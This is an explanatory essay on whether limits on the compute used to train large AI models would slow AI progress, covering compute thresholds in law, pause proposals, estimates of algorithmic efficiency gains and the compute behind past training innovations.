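# Do bans on training large AI models work?

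## What would a ban on training large models forbid?

A ban on training large AI models is a limit, in law or by agreement, on how much computation anyone may use to train a single model. Since about 2010, developers have made models more capable largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, both of which require more computation. If size makes models capable, a limit on size should limit capability and so delay the very capable systems that some people fear could help someone build a biological weapon, run cyberattacks or escape human control. Whether a ban would achieve that delay depends first on what exactly it forbids, and people use the word "ban" for several quite different rules.

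### What a training run is

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, called an architecture. The parameters start out close to random, and a training run adjusts them. The developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and a program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The computers repeat this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

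Training a model consists of arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic step on a chip. The total for one model is its training compute. FLOP are easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of such steps a chip performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Institute for Law and AI) likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres at the time, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law, would occupy some 53,000 such chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year. Real runs need more chips or more time, since chips rarely reach their rated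 speed.

Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text and other data. Post-training then makes the model useful, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a program strengthens whatever earned a high score. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Running the finished model is called inference. Answering one user takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model answers so many users that its total inference compute can be many times its training compute.

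A ban has to specify which stages of training count toward its limit. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. Fine-tuning, they found, usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, and developers repeat it so often that regulators could hardly keep up. Yet they also say that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Leaving it out does little harm in a rule that only triggers paperwork, but a developer forbidden to use more compute for pretraining has a strong incentive to put compute into whatever the ban doesn't count. Since 2024, developers have also put far more compute into reinforcement learning than Heim and Koessler's percentages suggest.

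### What more compute buys

Scaling laws are the reason anyone thinks of compute as a handle on capability. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's size and data to its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted this curve:

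L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The compute is roughly 6 × N × D, because each token requires about six operations per parameter. The first term, 1.69, represents the part of text that no model of this family could predict, however large. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow.

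Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger raises compute a hundredfold, to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and lowers the loss to 1.81. This halves the reducible part of the loss, which is everything above 1.69. A legal maximum of 10^25 FLOP would have kept this family of models from getting below a loss of about 1.85.

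The constants describe only one architecture, one training method and one kind of data. Even for those, they are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, refitted the law in 2024 and got different values. A better method or cleaner data gives a new curve, with a lower loss for the same compute. A limit on compute caps the product of N and D, but developers can still improve everything else in the formula.

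Loss is also only an indirect measure of what people care about. It falls smoothly as compute grows, but the ability to do a particular task may improve suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because the tests give no credit for nearly correct answers. The article argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, as with a mathematics problem or a car that either crashes or does not. Whichever view is right, someone setting a limit can't tell from loss alone how much compute it takes for a dangerous ability to appear.

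### Why regulators count compute

Regulators who want to single out the most powerful models could test what each model can do, but only after it has been trained. Compute is known in advance. A developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run plans the size of the model and its data beforehand, and can calculate the compute from them by simple multiplication. Heim and Koessler emphasize this advantage, which is close to indispensable for a ban, since a rule that forbids a training run has to apply before the run starts.

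Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is easy to check and hard to evade. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate and can be compared across different hardware. Outsiders can check it without seeing the developer's code or data, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. On their rather optimistic assumption about rental prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold affects a few rich companies but not universities or start-ups. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping its abilities, but using less compute with the same method makes the model worse, which is what the regulator wanted.

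*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges that holding the method fixed is a large condition. It treats improvements in method as gradual progress that regulators can answer by updating the threshold, not as evasion. It also accepts much of the criticism from Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who argued in 2024 that compute is a poor stand-in for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. As an example of a small but dangerous system, the paper cites MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to look for poisons. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons agents.

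Both works conclude from this that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer review, and that the review should determine what happens next. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the measure, the milder and more provisional the duties based on it should be. A ban is nearly the opposite of a mild, provisional duty, so the standard case for compute thresholds does not by itself support one, though advocates of a ban can fairly borrow it to explain why compute is practical to regulate. They also need to argue that the danger is so great, or closer review so unreliable, that a crude limit now is better than a precise one later.

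### Threshold, cap and halt

Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

If a law sets a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer may still train a model with more compute than that, but must give the authorities or the public information such as test results, a safety plan or notice of accidents.

Under a training-run cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP must shrink it to a third of that size. It may still train one model up to the limit, then another, and use the compute it has saved for experiments. If the cap covers only pretraining, the developer may use the difference for post-training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals for a top threshold like this, above which nobody may develop a model, with narrow exceptions such as an international safety consortium or a run with strong evidence that it is safe.

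Under a halt to frontier training, the company may not start any run that would produce a model more capable than today's best, however much compute the run uses. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be unlawful if much better methods made the resulting model that capable. A halt covers more than a cap, but someone has to predict how capable a model will be before it is trained. Compute was an attractive measure because it avoids that prediction.

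Licensing falls between the first two. A US bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to get a permit before training. The more often the authority refuses permits, the closer licensing comes to a cap.

The laws now on the books set thresholds above which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training, including post-training, took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and demand that a provider withdraw a particular model from the market, but it cannot forbid a training run for its size. In the United States, President Biden's executive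 order of October 2023 made developers report on models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report critical incidents, with heavier duties for companies whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which supported all three state laws, describes them as transparency legislation, which is accurate because a company that makes the required disclosures may train a model of any size.

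### From the 2023 letter to the delays of 2026

The best-known call to go further came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

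The letter's request counts as a temporary halt in the terms used above, since it limited models by their power and gave no FLOP figure. A rough equivalent in compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats 10^26 FLOP as about five times what GPT-4 took to train. But a cap at that figure would have allowed any model that was more powerful than GPT-4 and used less compute, while the letter's limit would not.

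No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that his company was not then training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Google presented Gemini Ultra, another model above 10^25 FLOP, in December. Governments did act within the year, though on a different request. The White House collected voluntary safety commitments, the executive order introduced its reporting threshold, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. The episode shows that six months of public pressure, backed by famous names, were not enough to make any leading company stop voluntarily. It is a poor test of what a binding rule would do, because nobody was obliged to follow the letter.

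Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine that same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He proposed a limit on the compute anyone may use to train a system, to be lowered over the years as training methods become more efficient. Most later schemes have also had to account for these efficiency gains.

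If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every T years, a ceiling on training compute that starts at C must fall to C × 2^(−t/T) within t years to keep capability from rising. If T is one year, for example, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP has to fall to 10^24 in a little over three years and to 10^23 in under seven.

Lowering the ceiling over time corrects the weakness of a fixed ceiling, but it gives up much of what made compute attractive to regulators, because the rule would spread from a few giant companies to a great many small ones. More than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, compared with two in 2017. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about $70,000, which a university department could afford. For ordinary reporting thresholds, Heim and Koessler list better methods as a reason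 to lower them, but also give reasons to raise them, including the growing number of modest organisations that falling prices bring into scope and the chance that models of a given size turn out to be harmless.

MIRI returned to the idea in 2025 with a draft international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit training and prohibit some kinds of research. The research prohibition implies that MIRI did not expect a limit on the size of training runs to be enough while research into better methods continued.

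By the autumn of 2026 the leaders of two large AI companies were asking for a slower pace, though not through a ban on training large models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build AI safely. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones during the first 14 days after training,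 while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. Neither measure limits the size of a model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) sharply criticizes this approach, comparing the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of a canyon who needs to stop rather than brake a little.

OpenAI's proposal, also from November, is closer to a cap. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits set mainly by perplexity, and to stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems reaches a defined milestone. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, L, so the two models in the example above have perplexities of about 6.9 and 6.1. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed the plan. Unlike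 a limit on FLOP, a limit on perplexity does not loosen when methods improve, because a model that predicts text too well breaks the limit however little compute it took. Before training, though, a developer can only forecast a model's perplexity. Rival companies would also have to measure it on the same texts and in the same units, since perplexity per token depends on how a company splits text into tokens.

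### Slower than what, for how long, and for whom?

Whether a ban "works" depends on how long it delays a given level of capability, such as a model that can do a month of a skilled engineer's work unaided. The delay is the difference between the date some developer would reach that level without the ban and the presumably later date with it. Nobody can observe both dates, so every estimate of the delay depends on assumptions about how AI progresses, mostly about how much of that progress comes from the size of training runs.

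The comparison also needs a baseline. A cap might look useful compared with no restrictions but weak compared with a limit on research compute, which covers all the compute companies use to make future models more capable, including small experiments. The delay may also differ between capability levels. A cap set just above the largest current runs delays nothing at first, but the delay grows as the runs developers would have launched exceed the cap. Better methods reduce the cap's effect throughout. If the ban ends, the chips and ideas accumulated during it (called an overhang) may let developers make up much of the lost ground quickly.

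Finally, a cap only restricts developers who would otherwise exceed it. A company whose largest run is a tenth of the limit loses nothing, and it gains on the leaders while they are held at the limit. The same is true between countries if only some of them adopt the rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accounts for this by defining pacing as controlling when developers in a particular country, or in all countries together, may build systems that exceed a stated level of capability. A claim that a ban would slow AI is incomplete without a capability level, a baseline and a jurisdiction. Even if all developers worldwide obeyed, the ban's effect would still depend on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

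## How quickly does a fixed limit lose its force?

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give GPT-3 as an example. Training it in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million at cloud prices, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. Some of the saving may come from cheaper chips, which don't affect a limit on the number of operations (FLOP) used in training. Such a limit weakens only when reaching the same performance takes fewer operations.

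If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a capability that took an old method 10^25, it has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. A developer who adopts it has ten times as much "effective compute" with the same chips. The compute needed for a given capability falls by some factor r each year. Published estimates of r range from about 3 to about 60, partly because they measure different things.

### What the estimates measure

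The best-known figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predict text from a few standard collections. They then modified Hoffmann's scaling law so that each passing year multiplies a model's effective parameters and training data by constant factors, which treats newer models as if they were larger. The fit showed that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes r about 2.8, which people usually round to 3. The figure covers only pretraining and describes a past period, since the data end before developers put much compute into reinforcement learning.

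Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists the eight-month figure alongside Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x a year and an estimate of about 3x based on the falling prices of open models.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) measures general capability instead of loss, using a score that a statistical model infers from results on many benchmarks. Its main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x. As a check, the researchers also looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The median fall was about 10x a year, but individual cases ranged from 2x to 400x, and the researchers call this method "quite unreliable".

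MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) measures something narrower, the rate at which the smallest training run that can match a capability shrinks once someone has reached it. In it, Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope across levels was a 16x reduction in compute per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57x, rounded up to 60x in the title. He forecast a reduction of about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

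The newest estimate is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that reviews all of these. Its author's best guess, counting post-training, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

### Why they disagree, and which one suits a ban

Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know it can be done and can use the first model to train their own. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The apparent saving is huge because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the large model. MIRI's catch-up figures include gains from distillation, while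 Ho's pretraining figure excludes both distillation and post-training.

The measurements are also noisy. In the full version of MIRI's post, the yearly factor is about 2x at one score level and about 30,000x at another. A reader objected that a method with such a spread can't be trusted. The reader suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were distorting the results, because their developers had reputedly used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and recalculated. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the reader withdrew that objection but maintained that newer models may be better trained for benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference. Even so, the reader forecast a fall of about 13x at one score level over the following year, well above the older figure of 3x.

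*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) showed that estimates of progress could also change about tenfold depending on whether the performance target was easy or difficult. Early models can reach an easy target by using more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant, but almost no amount of compute would have got them to a difficult one. The statistical models also falsely assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. An Epoch AI author concedes that, with this assumption corrected, progress might be as much as nine times slower than one of the author's own papers had estimated.

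For a ban, the right figure depends on whether anyone has already built the capability. If a government sets the cap below today's largest models, other developers can still learn from those models, so the catch-up rates of 16x to 60x are the relevant ones. Epoch AI points out that if no one has trained a model beyond 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't take anyone past them. A cap that everybody obeys would create that situation for everything above it. Rates of 3x to 10x therefore seem a better guide to how soon capped developers would reach new capabilities, though nobody has measured r in a world with a cap.

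### How long a limit lasts

Suppose a capability needs N FLOP today and the law allows C, which is less. After t years the capability needs only N / r^t. The cap stops excluding it when that amount has fallen to C, so r^t = N/C, and taking logarithms gives

t = log(N/C) / log(r)

If a cap is set at 10^25 FLOP and a capability now takes 10^27 FLOP to train, the capability needs 100 times as much compute as the cap allows. At r = 3, the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, so the cap blocks the capability for log(100)/log(3), or about 4.2 years. The table gives the number of years for other values.

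| r (fall per year) | Gap of 10 | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 16x | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Making the cap stricter adds little time, because the time depends on the logarithm of the gap. Cutting the cap to a tenth of its size adds 2.1 years at the slowest rate (r = 3) and less than seven months at the fastest (r = 60), however strict the cap was before. If r is 60, a cap a thousand times below what some dangerous capability requires excludes it for less time than a cap ten times below would if r is 3. The uncertainty about r therefore matters more than any change to the cap that legislators are likely to negotiate.

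The falling ceiling that Yudkowsky proposed would have to drop tenfold in about two years if r is 3, but in ten months if r is 16. At the slower rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Eventually the ceiling would fall to the level of computers that ordinary people own. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes from the published range of 3x to 60x that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as training. Barnett works at MIRI, which has long favoured strict limits, but the conclusion is hard to avoid at the upper end of that range.

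### How much progress an obeyed cap removes

A fixed limit can eventually fail to prevent any particular capability and still slow AI progress, because without it developers would have both better methods and larger training runs. Suppose better methods multiply effective compute by r each year, and without a limit developers would also multiply the compute used in their largest runs by g each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of g × r a year without a limit, and by a factor of r under a limit that holds the largest runs at their present size.

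Logarithms give the fairest comparison between the two. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that general capability scores of the kind Epoch AI uses rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. On that scale, the share of yearly growth that a cap removes is

log(g) / (log(g) + log(r))

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5x a year. The table shows the share removed at that rate and at a slower one, where the largest runs double each year.

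| r (fall per year) | Share removed if runs grow 5x | Share removed if runs grow 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 59% | 39% |
| 6x | 47% | 28% |
| 10x | 41% | 23% |
| 16x | 37% | 20% |
| 60x | 28% | 14% |

In the first row, effective compute grows 15x a year without a cap and 3x a year with one, so developers need almost two and a half years to make the progress they would otherwise make in one. At r = 16, the same progress takes about 19 months. In both cases, the cap would meaningfully slow developers but not come close to stopping them.

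The table has a second column of percentages because the 5x figure describes a long-term trend that may not hold now. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If developers already get most of their gains from sources other than larger training runs, a cap on the size of runs would slow progress less.

Both formulas assume that r is the same for small and large training runs, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains in pretraining to two changes, the move to the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and data. The benefit of the transformer grows with the size of the run. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have amounted to a gain of only about 20x, against an earlier estimate of 22,000x for the field as a whole. If much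 of the measured progress came from applying a few ideas at ever larger scale, r would fall once a cap stopped the scaling, and a limit would last longer than the first table indicates. Gains that appear only in very large runs need separate treatment, as does the question of whether researchers under a cap would keep finding improvements at the old rate.

### What efficiency gives to poor and rich developers

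Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling compute requirements. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. They cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which also helps those who are already ahead.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large investor who develops the most advanced models, a company with a middling budget, and a group of academics or hobbyists with very little money. The investor is the first to reach some capability X. By the time the company can afford X, the investor has reached a further capability, Y. Later the academics reach X too. The order stays the same provided that budgets stay constant, that all three benefit equally from new methods and chips, and that they can use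 only models they have trained themselves. They acknowledge that the real world departs from these conditions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, while a company that publishes a model's parameters makes the model's abilities available to everyone at once.

A cap at the size of the investor's current training runs would barely change the access effect. The company and the academics train far below that size, so they would reach X on the same dates as without a cap.

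Before the cap, cheaper chips and growing budgets let developers use more compute in their largest training runs each year. Under the cap, neither can increase the compute in a single run, so only better methods still advance the frontier. Most of what the cap blocks is therefore the discovery of new capabilities by the richest developers.

Suppose the investor's largest run is 100 times the size of the company's. The company spends the same amount every year, so its runs grow only because chips get cheaper, by about 1.3x a year. Without a cap, the investor scales up 5x a year, and after three years its runs are about 5,700 times as large as the company's. If a cap holds the investor's runs at their current size, the ratio after three years is about 46.

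A fixed limit on training roughly serves the aim of postponing capabilities that nobody has yet, but it is a poor way to keep existing dangerous capabilities out of many hands, because the cost of reproducing them falls quickly. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. It projected that even developers cut off from better chips would trail the frontier by only two to three years, provided that new methods remained widely available.

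The narrower lead may also make it harder to defend against dangerous uses of AI. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to groups with small budgets. During this period the leaders can warn governments and use their stronger models to build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. A cap holds back the strongest defender along with everyone else at the limit. How much this matters depends on the danger. In some fields, perhaps including biology, a better model may not help a defender much against an attacker with a somewhat weaker one.

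### Do fixed budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage shrinks in the end even when nobody restrains them. They compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough at that point for about 10^20 FLOP. One goes on spending $1,000 on each model and the other spends 3.57 times more every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4x a year and methods that improve 2.8x. Loss follows a scaling law in effective compute C:

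L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

At first the richer developer's lead grows. But neither developer can get its loss below 1.7, and each further reduction takes more compute than the last, so the poorer one eventually starts to catch up. With these numbers, the gap in loss is widest after about 3.3 years, at roughly 0.20. After ten years it has shrunk to about 0.09, even though the richer developer by then spends about $340 million on a model and the poorer one still spends $1,000.

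A developer under a cap is like the poor developer here, except that it can't do a bigger training run when chips get cheaper. If we put a cap into the same formula, with r = 2.8 and uncapped growth of 5x a year, the gap between capped and uncapped models peaks a little before the fourth year and then narrows. Judged by loss alone, even a perfectly obeyed cap would make less and less difference after that.

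The argument depends heavily on the measure used and on the scaling law. With an older estimate of the scaling law's exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn, and they are unsure whether the result holds with reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models priced within a fixed range for use, the gap to the best has narrowed quickly, but when they sorted models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

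A year later Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, worked out when its result holds. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, a trailing developer whose effective compute keeps growing eventually catches up with the leader, because both approach the same limit. On measures without an upper limit, the leader generally keeps a lead unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

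Whether a smaller model is good enough can depend on how people use the same ability. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. Success can't exceed 100%, so a smaller model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. If a task has many steps and the agent has a small chance of failing at each, halving that chance roughly doubles the length of task it can finish. On the usual scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, but each further halving still helps, so the larger model stays better for this engineer.

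Some dangers have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement adds less harm than crossing that threshold did. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls on compute delay such capabilities but do not permanently prevent them. Other dangers, such as the number of targets a model can attack or the speed at which it finds ways to break in, have no obvious upper limit. For these, a cap could keep models permanently weaker than they would otherwise have been. But the weaker models can still become as dangerous as those the ban was meant to prevent, because as long as r stays above 1, a developer under a fixed cap eventually reaches any given level of capability that more compute could have reached.

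## Could the improvements in today's models have been found under a cap?

A fixed cap becomes less effective only if researchers keep finding better methods while obeying it. They find most of these methods by training one model with a new idea and another without it, then comparing the two. A cap would hold back this progress if the experiments require very large models, but researchers could carry on almost as before if small models are enough.

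In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each method used in two openly published models, Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Barnett then counted how many of those methods would have fitted under caps of various sizes.

### How Barnett built the catalogue

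Barnett picked Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were state-of-the-art open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. Llama 3 builds on two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 on DeepSeek-V2, so Barnett went through all five. He catalogued each method that a developer had used in pretraining or had cited as the inspiration for something it used, whether or not the method was famous. The catalogue has 36 innovations, including changes to the architecture, ways of cleaning data, rules for adjusting parameters, and many techniques for dividing a training run among chips.

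For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper, including comparison models, and noted the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, for example, is the architecture of nearly all current language models. Its inventors did all the training for their 2017 paper on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, using about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, repeating all of that training today would cost about $28.

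Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. Nearly all of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Since they don't change the trained model, their inventors didn't need to train one in full and could show the speed-up by running a few training steps on a large number of chips.

### About half fit within GPT-2's compute

Barnett considered a cap on the total FLOP a researcher may use in a given period and a cap on the combined speed of the chips a researcher may own. Researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations under a FLOP cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That is roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the European Union's threshold. A limit of eight H100 chips, which fit in one server, gave about the same result.

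| Innovation | Year | Purpose | FLOP | Within GPT-2's compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | yes |
| AdamW | 2017 | adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | yes |
| Transformer | 2017 | architecture | 4.0 × 10^19 | yes |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | encodes the order of tokens | 9.6 × 10^19 | yes |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | yes |
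| Line-level de-duplication | 2019 | removes repeated lines from web text | 2.8 × 10^21 | no |
| Tensor parallelism | 2019 | splits a model's layers across chips | 7.0 × 10^22 | no |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | balance model size and data | 1.1 × 10^23 | no |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | activates only part of the model for each token | 1.2 × 10^23 | no |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | no |

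In the full catalogue, 21 of the 36 entries used 2 × 10^21 FLOP or less. Without the nine that used negligible compute, the count is 12 of 27. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

The evidence for the hardware result is weaker. Barnett could establish which chips the researchers used for only 23 innovations, 14 of which took no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. Of the 13 innovations whose hardware is unknown, 12 used more FLOP than GPT-2, so a complete record might well show a smaller share. But researchers can get around a limit on chips by running them longer. Eight H100s at their rated speed perform 10^23 FLOP in about five months. The innovations that depend on a lot of hardware are techniques for making thousands of chips work together, which would be of little use under a ban on large training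 runs. Developing one of these, PTD-P, took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

A training-run cap would have blocked less than either of Barnett's limits, because it applies to each run separately, while Barnett adds up all the runs in a paper. The Chinchilla scaling laws, for example, are on the high-compute side of the table, but Hoffmann and colleagues used less than 3 × 10^20 FLOP on average for each of their 400-odd models. The entry that used the most compute, multi-token prediction, took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP for all its experiments. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that MIRI's draft international agreement would limit a single training run to 10^24 FLOP. That limit is far lower than most proposed caps, but it would have allowed every experiment in the catalogue.

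### Innovations are getting more expensive

The cheap innovations are mostly the older ones.

| Published | 2 × 10^21 FLOP or less | More |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 9 | 2 |
| 2021–2023 | 12 | 5 |
| 2024 | 0 | 8 |

Leaving out innovations that took negligible compute, Barnett found that the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9x to 3.4x. The combined speed of the chips used grew about 2.1x a year. The computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation.

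If this growth continues, a fixed cap will restrict research more every year. Suppose a typical innovation now takes a tenth of the compute that a cap allows. If the compute required grows 2.5x a year, it will reach the cap in about two and a half years. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, and that caps at this level might then slow progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute developers used to train the largest models in 2025.

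The calculations in the previous section leave out this trend because they hold the yearly fall in compute requirements constant. If improvements take more and more compute to find, a fixed cap should last longer than those calculations indicate.

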